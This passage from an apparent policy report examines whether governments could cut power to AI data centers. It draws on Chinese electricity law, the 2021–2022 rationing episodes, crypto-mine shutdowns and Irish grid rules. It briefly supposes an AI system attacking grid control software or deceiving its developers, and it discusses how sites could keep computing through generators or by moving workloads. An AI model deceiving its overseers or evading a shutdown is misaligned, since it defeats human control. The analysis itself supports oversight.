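Protecting important customers can also make a grid cut less effective. County and higher-level authorities designate some customers as important power users, which must have their own emergency power. Data centers with this designation are therefore the most likely to keep running after a breaker opens.

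### Cutting power when there is no shortage

The Electricity Law of 1995 requires suppliers to provide power continuously while generation and supply are working normally. A supplier may interrupt service for maintenance, lawful rationing or illegal use by the customer, and it normally has to give notice. A customer who objects can complain to the electricity authorities. The law also forbids unlawful interference with dispatch, so a local official has little legal basis for phoning a control room and demanding that it switch off a company.

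The dispatch regulations give duty staff wide powers in an emergency, but the emergencies they list concern the grid. Staff may ration power after a serious equipment failure, when voltage or frequency leaves its permitted range, when lines are overloaded, or when something else threatens the safe operation of the grid. An AI system attacking the grid's control software would qualify, and so might a training cluster whose demand swung sharply enough to destabilize nearby equipment. The emergency powers would not cover an AI system that was deceiving its developers while drawing a steady 100 MW.

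The State Council's revised *电力安全事故应急处置和调查处理条例* (2026), on accidents in the power system, strengthens the dispatchers' authority without changing this purpose. It requires electricity users to obey unified dispatch, and the same article requires dispatch centers to keep strictly to the law when they control the grid. The regulation, issued as Order 845, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The regulation could make dispatchers more cautious about cutting power. It grades accidents by how much load the grid loses, and *县域用电怎么管？新规来了* (廖, 2026) explains that the revision extends this grading to ordinary counties with a load above 180 MW. Losing 70 percent of such a county's load will count as an accident. A deliberate, lawful cut presumably wouldn't count, but in a rural county where data centers use most of the electricity, dispatchers would want a written order before disconnecting all the data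 centers.

The Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024, fits an AI emergency better than the electricity rules do. After a "social security incident", a category that covers threats to public order and safety, the government in charge of the response may control the supply of electricity, fuel, gas and water in a particular area, even if there is no shortage. Control over fuel would include diesel, which a grid cut would not affect. The drafters were thinking of riots and attacks, and it is uncertain whether a dangerous AI model would count as such an incident, especially before it had done any harm.

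The government could also ban the computing first and then treat its electricity use as illegal. The campaign against cryptocurrency mines is a partial precedent. But gaps in the electricity law probably wouldn't delay the top leadership much if it wanted to cut a particular site's power within hours. The central government appoints the heads of State Grid and China Southern, and a company that lost power would have little hope of winning a quick court order against Beijing. The legal limits matter more for a province or city acting alone, since its officials would have to justify the decision to their superiors.

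### What 16 data centers did in Shanghai

In July 2026, State Grid's Shanghai company tested how much data centers could reduce their demand together. 王 and 李 (2026) report that 16 data centers cut their grid power by up to 97.8 MW within two hours. They included sites belonging to China Telecom, Alibaba and GDS, a large data center company. State Grid described the cut as the largest such adjustment in any Chinese city at the time.

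The test used three methods, and their effects on computing are very different:

- **Reducing load.** Operators adjusted air conditioning, tanks of chilled water, batteries and some computing equipment. This accounted for 13 of the 17 recorded actions. A site that lets its chilled water do the cooling for an hour can draw much less power while every chip keeps working.
- **Moving load to diesel.** Three actions replaced some or all of a site's grid power with its own generators. The purpose was to keep the computing going.
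- **Moving the computing elsewhere.** One action shifted work to a data center in another region. The local chips did less, but the work continued.

State Grid has not published how much of the 97.8 MW reduction came from each method, so the total can't be converted into an amount of computing that stopped. That amount may have been close to zero. Li (2026), in *Shanghai's computing-grid coordination marks a national first*, compares the reduction to turning off almost 140,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 700 watts each. Even as a measure of electricity, 60,000 would be closer, because the 700-watt figure leaves out cooling and the rest of each server. More important, much of the reduction came from equipment other than chips.

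The data centers' reduction was also small, about 0.2 percent of the 44 GW summer peak that Shanghai expected. In the same summer, the city's virtual power plants reached a measured response of 1.65 GW, according to China Daily's *Shanghai spearheads advanced digital electricity management ecosystem* (2026). These plants are networks of batteries, chargers, air conditioners and other flexible equipment that the grid company can call on together. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's site in northern Hebei has 169 MW of computing hardware, which is more than the whole reduction in the data center test.

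In a quicker test in that part of Hebei, 11 computing centers freed more than 100 MW in about 10 minutes during an evening peak in August, according to an engineer quoted by Yicai Global. This indicates how fast Chinese operators can respond when they have prepared and want to cooperate. Yicai Global's report doesn't explain how the centers did it, and an operator trying to save a valuable training run might cooperate much less.

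Moving computing work between provinces is still at an early stage. *State Grid and China Telecom successfully transfer computing power across provinces* (Wang, 2025) describes an automated transfer between Shanghai and Fujian in December 2025. In a separate three-day trial, a China Telecom company distributed more than 280,000 requests among AI models in Shanghai, Anhui and Xinjiang according to electricity prices, and cut its power costs by about 31 percent. The models produced about 33 million tokens (word fragments), which one modern AI server could produce in a few hours. The trial in Qinghai in July 2026 used about 200 servers and allowed the province to use an extra 984 kWh of renewable electricity, less than a 100 MW data center uses in a minute.

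These tests give the grid companies contacts, measurements and control links at data centers that would be valuable in an emergency. Shanghai is also planning standard rules for calling on data centers' diesel generators, which should give officials a better record of the backup power at each site. But operators are also learning to keep their services running without grid power. With the usual day's notice, they could move urgent work to another province before the power went off, so a cut meant to stop a particular model would have to come without the notice that makes ordinary load management tolerable.

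### Building the grid to keep computing on

The government is improving its control over demand while also spending heavily to keep AI sites from losing power. Its policy of coordinating computing and electricity (*suandian xietong*) entered the annual government work report in March 2026 as part of a program of new infrastructure. The policy requires very large AI clusters to develop in step with their power supply, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). The aims are to connect data centers sooner, use more wind and solar power and reduce strain at peak times.

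Shaoguan, a city in northern Guangdong, has spent 1.7 billion yuan (about $240 million) on a power supply that protects its computing centers from outages, according to *算电协同护航广东“智能经济”提质奋进* (王, 许 and 刘, 2026). Two substations feed the centers through two physically separate lines. If one supply fails, the other takes over automatically. The provincial grid company has also spent more than 650 million yuan on three new substations, which support 22 major computing projects.

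This makes a deliberate cut slightly more complicated. If a dispatcher opened the breaker on only one line, the automatic equipment could restore power from the other substation before the batteries ran down. A crew that had planned for a single breaker would not expect this. The dispatcher would have to open both lines and block the transfer, which might add only minutes because China Southern runs both substations and knows how the system works.

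Local governments' financial interest in data centers is a larger obstacle to cutting their power than the engineering. Shaoguan's projects are supposed to bring in more than 60 billion yuan of industrial investment once all are complete. The officials who would put data centers on a rationing list answer to the same city and provincial governments that recruited the data centers. In an ordinary shortage, these officials have good reason to close a cement works first. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 TWh by 2030, around 6 percent of national demand, up from less than 2 percent in 2025. Grid companies will then be more tempted to cut data centers to save power, but data centers will also be more important to many local economies.

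The policy may help a central government determined to stop AI computing more than it hinders it. Liao Yu, an energy specialist at an industry association, says American technology companies employ hundreds of people to secure their own electricity, while Chinese ones generally rely on the grid and may have no energy specialists. In northern Hebei, connecting to a high-voltage substation takes at least three to five years, so a company that lost its connection could not quickly build another. As long as Chinese AI developers depend on the grid this heavily, Beijing can probably disconnect most of their large sites within a few hours of deciding to, once it has a list of addresses. The sites would then switch to their generators, which the grid companies cannot control remotely unless the owners have agreed to it.

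## China's power rationing in 2021 and 2022

At least 20 of China's 31 provincial-level regions restricted electricity use in September and October 2021, according to *Dwindling coal supplies and rising prices have created a widespread electricity crunch* (2021) by the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT). In August 2022, Sichuan told nearly all of its industry to stop for six days. Both measures were meant to save electricity and came before the 2023 national load management rules, but they are the best recent evidence of how Chinese officials cut off paying customers under pressure.

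### Coal plants that lost money by running

China had more than enough power plants to meet demand in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Why China has to ration electricity and how that could affect everyone* (2021). Many of them, however, lost money whenever they ran. Coal supplied more than two-thirds of the country's electricity, and coal plants bought their fuel at market prices but sold their power at prices the state controlled. Foreign orders had pushed electricity use up by 13.8 percent in the first eight months of the year, while coal production rose by only 4.4 percent.

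In September 2021, generating a kilowatt-hour in Guangdong cost almost 0.60 yuan, while the base tariff was just over 0.40 yuan, according to *Guangdong’s Factories Face Longer Power Cuts Amid Coal Shortage* (Lin, 2021). A 500 MW unit at full power would have lost nearly 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) an hour. Regulators let prices rise by 10 percent at most, which would have covered only about a fifth of the loss. An insider at the provincial grid company told Lin that a typical plant had two such units, with one idle and the other running at half capacity.

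Guangdong's power shortfall reached 10 percent in late September 2021, when demand hit a record 141 GW, according to Caixin's *How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage* (2021). In the northeastern province of Liaoning, State Grid projected a maximum shortfall of 5.39 GW, or 15 percent of the previous winter's peak. Guangdong rationed power for a total of 66 days in 2021, according to the provincial government's count in Caixin's *Guangdong Power Rationing Totaled 66 Days in 2021* (2022).

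### Rationing where there was enough power

Some provinces closed factories even though they had enough electricity. Under a policy called dual control, Beijing had given each province targets for total energy use and for energy use per unit of economic output. In August 2021, the NDRC announced that about two-thirds of the provinces had missed their targets in the first half of the year. Closing factories was the quickest way for officials to improve their third-quarter figures before the end of September.

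On 21 September 2021, officials in Zhejiang ordered 161 textile and dyeing companies to stop production immediately and stay closed until the end of the month. A local expert told Caixin that the cloth already in the dye vats would go to waste. The city of Yulin in Shaanxi planned to halve production in September, according to a Chinese news report reposted by Wenxuecity (2021). In Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021), Shi Xunpeng, an energy researcher in Sydney, describes local governments rationing power "even when there is not a shortage".

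The same briefing cites a Chinese magazine that attributed rationing in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Yunnan to energy targets, and rationing in Guangdong, Hunan and Anhui to real shortages. This division can't be exact, because Guangdong was short of power and had also received the NDRC's most serious warning about its targets.

Unlike a power cut, Zhejiang's order required the companies to stop working, whatever their source of electricity. A similar order would prevent a data center from running on its generators as well as on grid power.

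### Text messages and days off

Most of the industrial rationing followed a weekly schedule. It began in Guangdong in May 2021, when manufacturers received notices that allowed many of them to operate normally only four days a week (He, 2021, *Guangdong's Producers Face Electricity Shortages as Power Demand Climbs*). By late May, 17 cities in the province had imposed limits.

The second round was harsher. In September, a power supplier in Dongguan texted companies that it would cut off ordinary factories for four days that week and heavy users for five. Some factories elsewhere in Guangdong could produce on only one day a week. Jiangsu alternated two days with power and two days without, according to S&P Global (2021).

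Grid companies staggered the days off so that demand fell evenly across the week. If a city divides its factories into seven equal groups and closes each group four days a week on a staggered schedule, four groups are closed every day and the factories' load falls by about 57 percent. Guizhou also had a ranked list of which companies its grid companies were to cut first at each warning level.

Asia Times reports that plants in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and other Guangdong cities faced power limits or cuts every three or four days, sometimes without warning.

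Companies also found ways to limit the disruption. *Cities Across China's Industrial Heartland Now Rationing Power* (Murtaugh, 2021) reports that several in Guangdong bought portable generators. By October, so many firms were considering emergency generators that JETRO (2021), Japan's trade promotion agency, published advice for Japanese companies in China on the noise and pollution rules for using them. Energy Connects' *Guangdong Curtailing 11% of Peak Power Demand* reports that ASE, which packages and tests chips, closed its Kunshan plant from 27 to 30 September but arranged to ship products early. In these cases, demand on the grid fell by the amount needed, while some production continued or moved to other days.

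### The blackouts in the northeast

Liaoning also cut power to industry first. The province carried out three rounds of level 2 rationing, the second most severe of the four levels then in use, between 23 and 25 September. Supply still fell short of demand, partly because wind power had dropped sharply, and the grid operator cut power across 14 cities to prevent the grid from collapsing. Residential cuts began on 23 September without any announcement, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site.

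The cuts stopped traffic lights and elevators. At a Liaoning foundry, the ventilation failed during a sudden blackout and 23 people went to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Caixin's *Power Outages Are Putting Lives at Risk in China’s Energy-Rich Northeast* (2021). In neighboring Jilin, a utility warned customers to expect frequent "irregular, unplanned and unannounced" cuts until March 2022, according to The Diplomat's *Coal Shortages Force Blackouts Across China* (2021).

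A State Grid employee told Caixin that cutting power to households was a last resort in an emergency. Within days, the authorities in neighboring Heilongjiang promised to prioritize pandemic control, households, key public facilities and important customers, according to Global Times.

Liaoning's dispatchers seem to have had too little time to choose which customers to cut off. A grid operator that expects a shortage the next day can phone a list of factories. If the grid may collapse within minutes, the operator has to disconnect whole lines, along with any homes and traffic lights they supply. News reports do not cover how the dispatchers chose the lines, so it is hard to know how much of the damage they could have avoided by choosing better.

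### What happened to data centers in 2021

At least one large Chinese data center company lost some of its grid power and switched to generators. GDS Holdings (2021), one of the operators in the Shanghai test of 2026, told investors that it had spent 19 million yuan on backup power in the third quarter, during a period of limited grid supply. This power cost about three times as much as grid power, which the company typically bought for around 0.65 yuan per kilowatt-hour in its main markets. The spending would therefore have paid for roughly

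19,000,000 ÷ (3 × 0.65) ≈ 9.7 million kWh

of electricity. The company was using a little under 4.3 TWh a year at the time, an average of about 490 MW. Its generators thus supplied about 0.9 percent of the quarter's electricity, enough to run all its data centers for 20 hours. At 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour, they would have burned 2.4 million liters of diesel, or about 70 road tankers' worth.

The company said in its official results that grid supply was limited in "certain areas", so a few sites may have run on diesel for days while the rest were unaffected. It reported no interruption to its customers' computing. The shortage slowed growth, however, because many customers delayed moving servers into new halls. By November, grid supply was almost back to normal.

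Two competitors reported less disruption. Chindata's *CD Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) describes the effect on its operations as "next to zero" and attributes this to the company's choice of regions with plenty of energy. VNET (2021) mentioned only "some power control measures". All three companies were talking to investors and had reason to play down any trouble, but a long outage at a major site would have been hard to hide from customers.

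So data centers had no general exemption in 2021, although they seem to have been affected much less than factories. None of the three companies said whether officials had put its sites on a rationing list or whether the grid company had only asked them to switch to diesel.

Telecom sites fared worse in the northeast, where the power cuts interrupted 3G mobile coverage, according to Reuters' *China energy crunch triggers alarm, pleas for more coal* (2021). Mobile base stations usually have a few hours of battery power and no generator. The Spanish blackout was similar in that Vodafone's data centers stayed on while its mobile network lost capacity.

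Guangdong also prepared to shut some data centers down outright. Large projects in China must pass an official review of their energy use before construction. In notices from June and October 2021, the province required officials to shut down data centers that lacked this approval and failed to correct the problem by a deadline. GDS Holdings described the notices in its annual report for 2021, where it also warned investors that local governments might suspend grid power to meet energy targets and force the company onto its generators. Generators could not keep a data center running if officials ordered it to shut down, but the notices allowed such orders only against sites that lacked the required approval.

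### Sichuan in August 2022

Sichuan, in the southwest, produces about 30 percent of China's hydropower and normally sends a large surplus to other provinces. In the summer of 2022, a long drought and temperatures above 40°C halved its hydropower output, just as people turned up their air conditioning.

On 15 August 2022, the provincial economic department and State Grid's Sichuan company issued a joint emergency notice ordering all industrial users in 19 of the province's 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, effective the same day, according to *Sichuan cuts industrial power to support residents* (China Daily, 2022). The order exempted electricity used for "security purposes", according to *Why Is Southwest China's Chengdu Rationing Electricity* (That's), which probably means the power factories need for safety. Office buildings in Chengdu, the provincial capital, had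 to turn off their central air conditioning.

Stopping the factories did not prevent power cuts elsewhere. Two days later, Dazhou, a city of 5.4 million people, announced rolling blackouts of homes, offices and malls. Each part of the city would lose power for up to three hours, or longer if the shortfall was too big, according to the South China Morning Post. *Power Rationing in Sichuan, Chongqing Upends EV Charging, Battery Swapping* (Xiao, 2022) reports that some charging and battery-swap stations for electric cars in Chengdu also stopped operating. On 21 August, the province declared its highest level of energy emergency, and manufacturers learned that the shutdown would continue. Most restrictions ended by 29 August, according to Everstream Analytics, a supply-chain risk company.

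Public sources don't appear to report what happened to Sichuan's data centers. Chengdu has many of them and belongs to one of China's eight national computing hubs, so someone must have decided whether the order covered them. They may have counted as commercial users and kept their grid power, or run on diesel without anyone reporting it.

The accounts of GDS, which had been buying electricity directly in Chengdu, are weak evidence. GDS Holdings (2022) attributed that quarter's higher utility costs to the season and the additional space in use, and did not mention backup power. But running a 20 MW data center on generators for two weeks would have cost only about 13 million yuan at the 2021 price, or 0.7 percent of the company's cost of revenue for the quarter. The company could easily have left this cost out of its explanation.

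### Using the same methods against AI

Chinese officials were able to act fast. Zhejiang ordered 161 companies to stop at once, and Sichuan gave industry across the province less than a day to stop. These are the times from order to deadline, and nobody seems to have published how quickly the load fell. Most factory owners had little reason to resist, since they expected to reopen within days and could make up some of the lost production.

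The system was good at selecting whole industries but much worse at protecting particular customers once a shortage became severe. The failures in Liaoning would mostly not recur in a cut aimed at AI, because the grid would have enough power and dispatchers could spend an hour finding the right breakers. But neither episode tested whether officials could find and disconnect a few dozen sites whose owners wanted to stay hidden.

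Beijing controlled electricity prices and set the energy targets, but provinces and cities decided which factories to close, so the rationing is not proof of tight central command. The central government then had to restrain them. In October 2021, Premier Li Keqiang told certain regions to correct their "one-size-fits-all approach" and "campaign-style carbon reduction", according to journalist Xiaoying You's *How power shortages might ‘accelerate’ China’s climate action* (2021).

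This suggests that an order from Beijing to cut AI computing by a set percentage would work quickly but crudely. Local officials who feared missing the target might also close ordinary cloud data centers, because they are easier to find than AI training runs. Beijing would do better to send the grid companies a list of addresses to cut off, but nothing in 2021 or 2022 tested that method.

The largest difference between rationing power and stopping a dangerous AI model is how officials would measure success. In a shortage, a data center that switches to diesel has fully met the goal of reducing demand on the grid, even though every chip keeps running. At a site without generators, a rotating schedule would be nearly as ineffective at stopping a training run. With two days on and two days off, as in Jiangsu, a 60-day run that saved its checkpoints would finish in about 120 days. The delay might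 be useful, but a government facing a dangerous model would be unlikely to allow it to keep training half the time.

### Higher prices and looser targets

The central government first dealt with the coal problem by telling mines to produce more, releasing coal from state reserves and ordering energy companies to guarantee winter supplies "at all costs". From 15 October 2021, the NDRC moved all coal-fired power into the market and let its price vary by up to 20 percent from the baseline, with no upper limit for energy-intensive industries. Household prices remained stable.

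A 20 percent increase would have raised Guangdong's tariff to only about 0.48 yuan, still well below the September generating cost of almost 0.60. The new prices could therefore end generators' losses only if coal became cheaper. The increase also passed more of the cost to customers, including data centers. At GDS, the cost of electricity and other utilities rose from 28.8 percent of service revenue in the third quarter of 2021 to 31.6 percent a year later (GDS Holdings, 2022).

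Neither measure could refill Sichuan's reservoirs. The province aimed to have customers reduce peak demand by 3 percent through demand response by 2025, a cut that energy analysts Han and Chia (2022) estimated at 2 GW. This might prevent a mild shortage, but another drought like the one in 2022 would probably still force the province to close factories.

The NDRC began loosening the energy targets in September 2021, while the rationing was still spreading. Its revised policy exempted regions from the limit on total energy use if they met a stricter target for energy use per unit of output. It also let the central government manage the energy use of "key national projects" itself. A province would have less reason to close an AI data center with this status to meet its own target, and would probably want Beijing's approval first.

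## Cutting off cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest precedent for cutting power to AI data centers, because they are also halls full of computers doing one kind of work. Bitcoin mining machines guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second. The first miner to find an answer adds the next block of transactions to the currency's public record, called a blockchain, and earns new coins. China cut off its mines in 2021 because it disapproved of mining, and Kazakhstan did so in 2022 because it was short of electricity. Quebec's public utility reserves the right, in its price list, to interrupt power to mines.

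### Sichuan's two-day deadline

In May 2021, a financial committee of China's cabinet warned that it would crack down on mining to control financial risks. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan acted against mines over the next few weeks. Many miners expected Sichuan to be more lenient because its mines ran largely on hydropower, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). But on 18 June, the province's development and reform commission and its energy bureau ordered the mines there to close too.

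CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* includes a full translation of the order. The order gave local governments until 20 June to shut down 26 companies that State Grid's Sichuan branch had reported as suspected mines. State Grid and a provincial energy company had to help, while the commission monitored electricity use and reported daily. Power companies also had to check their other customers, immediately cut off any mines they found and report the results by 25 June. Local governments had to run their own searches and could not approve new mines.

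The order did not mention a shortage or cite the Electricity Law. It relied on the committee's meeting in Beijing and a meeting of the provincial government. Some miners moved to Sichuan every summer for the plentiful rainy-season hydropower, as Unlock Blockchain's *China's crackdown on bitcoin mining continues* explains. The province therefore cut off paying customers purely because of what their computers were doing, at a time when power was probably abundant. A cut aimed at AI would also have to single out customers by what their computers do.

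Three of the five largest mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power and share the earnings, lost 10 to 22 percent of their computing power within about a day, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). But Sichuan had prepared the list in advance. Its energy bureau had met state-owned power companies earlier in June to find out how many mines they supplied, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The 26 companies were easy to find because they had registered with the government and set up in designated industrial zones. Smaller mines bought electricity privately from small power plants, where State Grid could not see them. Officials in the city of Ya'an gave themselves a year to get rid of all the mines there.

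Officials later searched ordinary data centers for mining as well. Eleven national agencies issued a notice against mining in 2021. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization cited it in 2022 when it told data center companies to check their own sites and their customers for mining, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and damage to their official credit records. A government that can't tell what the chips in a building are doing could use the same method against AI by making the operator responsible for finding out.

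### How much mining stopped

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, publishes widely used estimates of where Bitcoin mining takes place. China's share of the global hashrate, the number of guesses miners make per second, had already fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. After the ban it dropped to practically zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3 percent in September, according to the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In January 2022 it was 21.1 percent.

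These estimates have serious weaknesses. A few mining pools tell the centre which countries their members' internet addresses belong to, and the centre assumes the rest of the network is similar. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the pools cover only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate. Miners can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be wherever the VPN's server is. Germany had 3 percent of the world's mining in the January 2022 data, although the centre knows of no significant mines there.

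So the zero is almost certainly wrong. Miners could hardly have built hidden mines on that scale in a month, and the centre thinks many had kept running over the summer behind foreign addresses. Its figures imply that the whole network averaged about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September, a rise of 16. China's reported hashrate rose by 30.5 EH/s, from nothing, over the same period. Unless miners elsewhere shut down that month, the centre must have counted at least 14.5 EH/s of Chinese mining under other countries in August. As a rough estimate, China's true share in August would then have been at least 12 percent, and about 25 percent if all the machines reported in September were already running.

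The total hashrate is better evidence that much of China's mining stopped, because analysts estimate it from how quickly the network finds new blocks, which a VPN doesn't affect. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, a week after Sichuan's deadline. That was about 70 percent below its level before the ban, though estimates for a single day are noisy and the real fall was probably smaller. By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, almost its earlier level, as owners shipped their machines abroad and miners elsewhere expanded.

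Mining later returned to China. The country had 14 percent of the world's hashrate in October 2025, according to Hashrate Index data in LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. That estimate also relies on internet addresses, but sales of mining machines support it. Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 30 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 3 percent in 2022. The network had grown so much that 14 percent was about 144 EH/s, more than the whole world's hashrate in August 2021. Much of the new mining is in Xinjiang, which has cheap electricity that it can't send to other provinces. Local officials and power companies may have had little reason to search for miners who were buying that electricity.

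### Kazakhstan's eight-day cut

Many Chinese miners moved to Kazakhstan, which had 18 percent of the world's hashrate by August 2021. The country's electricity use grew by more than 6 percent that year, three times the usual rate, and its power plants kept breaking down. On 21 January 2022, the state-run grid operator KEGOC canceled all planned supply to miners from 24 January until midnight on 31 January. Gkritsi (2022), in *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*, reports that KEGOC announced the cutoff in a memo, signed by one of its managing directors, to 196 companies that generate, transmit or trade electricity.

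The deadline came three days after the memo, and those days included a weekend. All 69 registered mining companies received letters about the cut, according to Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February*. The miners' association disputed the timing. It said KEGOC had stopped supplying miners as early as 17 January and the shutdown was costing them about $1 million a day, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*.

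The cut did not prevent a blackout in southern Kazakhstan on 25 January, which began with a fault in Uzbekistan. KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) states that mining did not cause the blackout. KEGOC had restricted the mines because of the wider shortage, to protect supplies to households and the rest of the economy.

Unregistered mines were much harder to stop. In a letter to a member of parliament, the Government of Kazakhstan (2022) put registered miners' demand at about 700 MW and said that illegal miners bought their power through local supply companies. They didn't need approval from the grid operator, KEGOC, so they stayed hidden from it. Inspections had cut off only 120 MW of illegal mining by 28 January. Between 18 and 20 February, teams of energy officials and police stopped another 34 sites using 202 MW, according to the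 Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*.

The Cambridge data also suggest that the cut was incomplete. If every mine in the country had stopped for eight days, the average hashrate for January would have fallen by about a quarter. The actual average was only 9 percent below October's peak, and part of that drop came from a week-long internet shutdown earlier in the month. However, this evidence is weak because the data are monthly and miners can distort them.

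The government then planned licenses, power quotas and higher taxes for miners. It also planned to review existing grid connections and disconnect customers whose activity differed from what they had declared. A similar rule for data centers would give a government a reason to cut off undeclared AI training without waiting for a shortage.

### Quebec's tariff

Hydro-Québec's Rate CB applies to customers with at least 50 kW of equipment for blockchain computing. *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), a Hydro-Québec filing with the province's energy regulator, lists the current terms: the 5 percent limit, two hours' notice and 300 hours a year mentioned earlier. The limit is a share of the customer's highest demand in the past 12 months, so a mine with a peak of 10 MW would have to stay below 0.5 MW during those hours, which might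 be enough to run the lights and a few machines.

Hydro-Québec relies on price to make the customer comply. It announces the interruption by phone or email, and treats a customer it can't reach as having refused. Electricity above the limit costs C$1 per kilowatt-hour, about 23 times the normal energy price for a large mine. Running the 10 MW mine at full power would cost an extra C$9,500 an hour, far more than it could earn. The same charge might not stop an AI developer with paying customers or an urgent training run. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.6 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, so keeping it on would cost about C$1.60 an hour.

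Hydro-Québec introduced these terms gradually. Its *Rate for Cryptographic Use Applied to Blockchains* (2021) limited interruptions for some existing customers to 100 hours in the first year and 200 in the second, before the full 300 hours applied from April 2023. Towns with their own electricity networks got easier terms. Hydro-Québec could normally ask them for only 100 hours of reductions each winter, and the towns could cut other customers' power use instead of the mines'. That substitution works for a utility that needs to save power on a cold evening, but a government trying to stop particular computers could not allow it.

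### How AI data centers differ from mines

Large AI data centers are easier to find than cryptocurrency mines and harder to rebuild elsewhere. But they are harder to cut off quickly, because many have backup power, share buildings with other customers and have more political support.

A mine normally stops as soon as it loses power. Few miners would find it worthwhile to run on generators, because diesel at a dollar a liter costs about 25 US cents per kilowatt-hour generated, several times what they usually pay for electricity. An outage costs a mine's owner income but doesn't interrupt services to hospitals or banks. Most conventional data centers have generators to prevent such interruptions, but an AI hall without backup power, like Microsoft's near Atlanta, would stop as quickly as a mine.

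Mining machines are about the size of a shoebox and work independently of one another. They need little more than electricity, cool air and a modest internet connection, so owners can move them abroad in shipping containers or scatter them among small power plants. A frontier training cluster depends on very fast cables between its chips and usually on a building designed for its cooling, so its owner could not move it to a disused warehouse in a few weeks. A power cut might therefore keep an AI cluster idle for longer than a mine, but a developer with spare chips in another country could have the model that ran on it back in use the same day.

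AI clusters are also easier to find than mines because a site drawing several hundred megawatts can't run unnoticed off a small hydropower plant. This advantage disappears when a cluster shares a large data center with other tenants. Sichuan's power companies could list suspected mines because mining was those customers' whole business, whereas an AI developer may rent one hall and share the building's grid connection. Cutting power to the developer alone would require opening breakers inside the building, so the government would need the data center operator's help or its own engineers on site.

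Mines were an easy political target. Hydro-Québec stopped issuing permits for new mines in 2018, and a formal moratorium followed in 2023. The Logic points out that almost the same argument could be made against AI data centers, which also provide few permanent jobs. But governments treat data centers more favorably. Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026) proposes charging them about 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. Mines would pay 19.5 cents, partly because they bring the province fewer economic benefits. The Régie de l'énergie (2026), Quebec's energy regulator, quotes the utility's argument that data centers are more strategic because they support technologies such as cloud computing and AI. British Columbia is reserving 300 MW for AI data centers and excluding mines from bidding for it.

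Even mines have some legal protection in Canada. In October 2026, a court struck down government decrees that supported the new rates for mines and data centers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). Hydro-Québec says it will keep seeking the increases. AI developers would surely go to court over a shutdown if companies are willing to do so over the price of electricity. They would also have much more money for lawyers than Sichuan's miners had, and courts would be more willing to hear them.

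## Ireland: control over new data center connections

Ireland has restricted new data center connections more heavily than most countries. From November 2021, its rules kept nearly all new data centers off the grid, while those that already had contracts continued to grow. Since December 2025, a large data center has been able to apply again if its owner also provides a power plant of matching size. Those plants could make a later cut to grid power less effective, depending on how they connect to the site.

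### Who decides

The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), an independent regulator, sets the rules for connecting to the grid. EirGrid, the grid operator, applies them on the high-voltage transmission network, and ESB Networks does so on the local distribution network. The state owns all of EirGrid and nearly all of ESB, the parent company of ESB Networks. ESB employees own the rest.

State ownership gives Irish ministers much less control than it gives the Chinese leadership. The CRU answers to a parliamentary committee, not the minister, according to a statement in the records of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). The minister had earlier reported having "no function in the matter of grid connections" (Oireachtas, 2022). The Electricity Regulation Act 1999 lets the CRU direct both companies on the terms of access to the grid. A minister who wanted to keep a new AI data center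 off the grid would have to persuade the CRU or ask parliament to change the law.

### How Dublin ran out of room

About 97 percent of Ireland's data centers are in Dublin, according to *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson. The city could take so many because its grid had spare capacity. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) attributes that capacity to 220,000-volt and 400,000-volt lines built in the 1970s and 1980s, including two from the Moneypoint power station on the west coast.

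That capacity is largely gone. Data centers now have contracts for more than 2 GW, mostly around Dublin, while total demand on the island peaks at about 7.5 GW. If data centers drew all the power their contracts allow, they would account for nearly a third of demand in the Republic. Moving so much power into one region can overload lines, cables and transformers.

A short circuit on Dublin's grid could also produce more current than some circuit breakers can handle, which would endanger equipment and people. Every nearby generator feeds current into a short circuit, and the breakers have to interrupt the total. EirGrid wants to build more 400,000-volt lines so that it can divide the older network into sections with lower short-circuit currents. Until it does, it can't connect new generators to the 220,000- and 110,000-volt networks around the city. This became a serious obstacle for data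 centers once the regulator required them to provide their own generators.

### A moratorium in all but name

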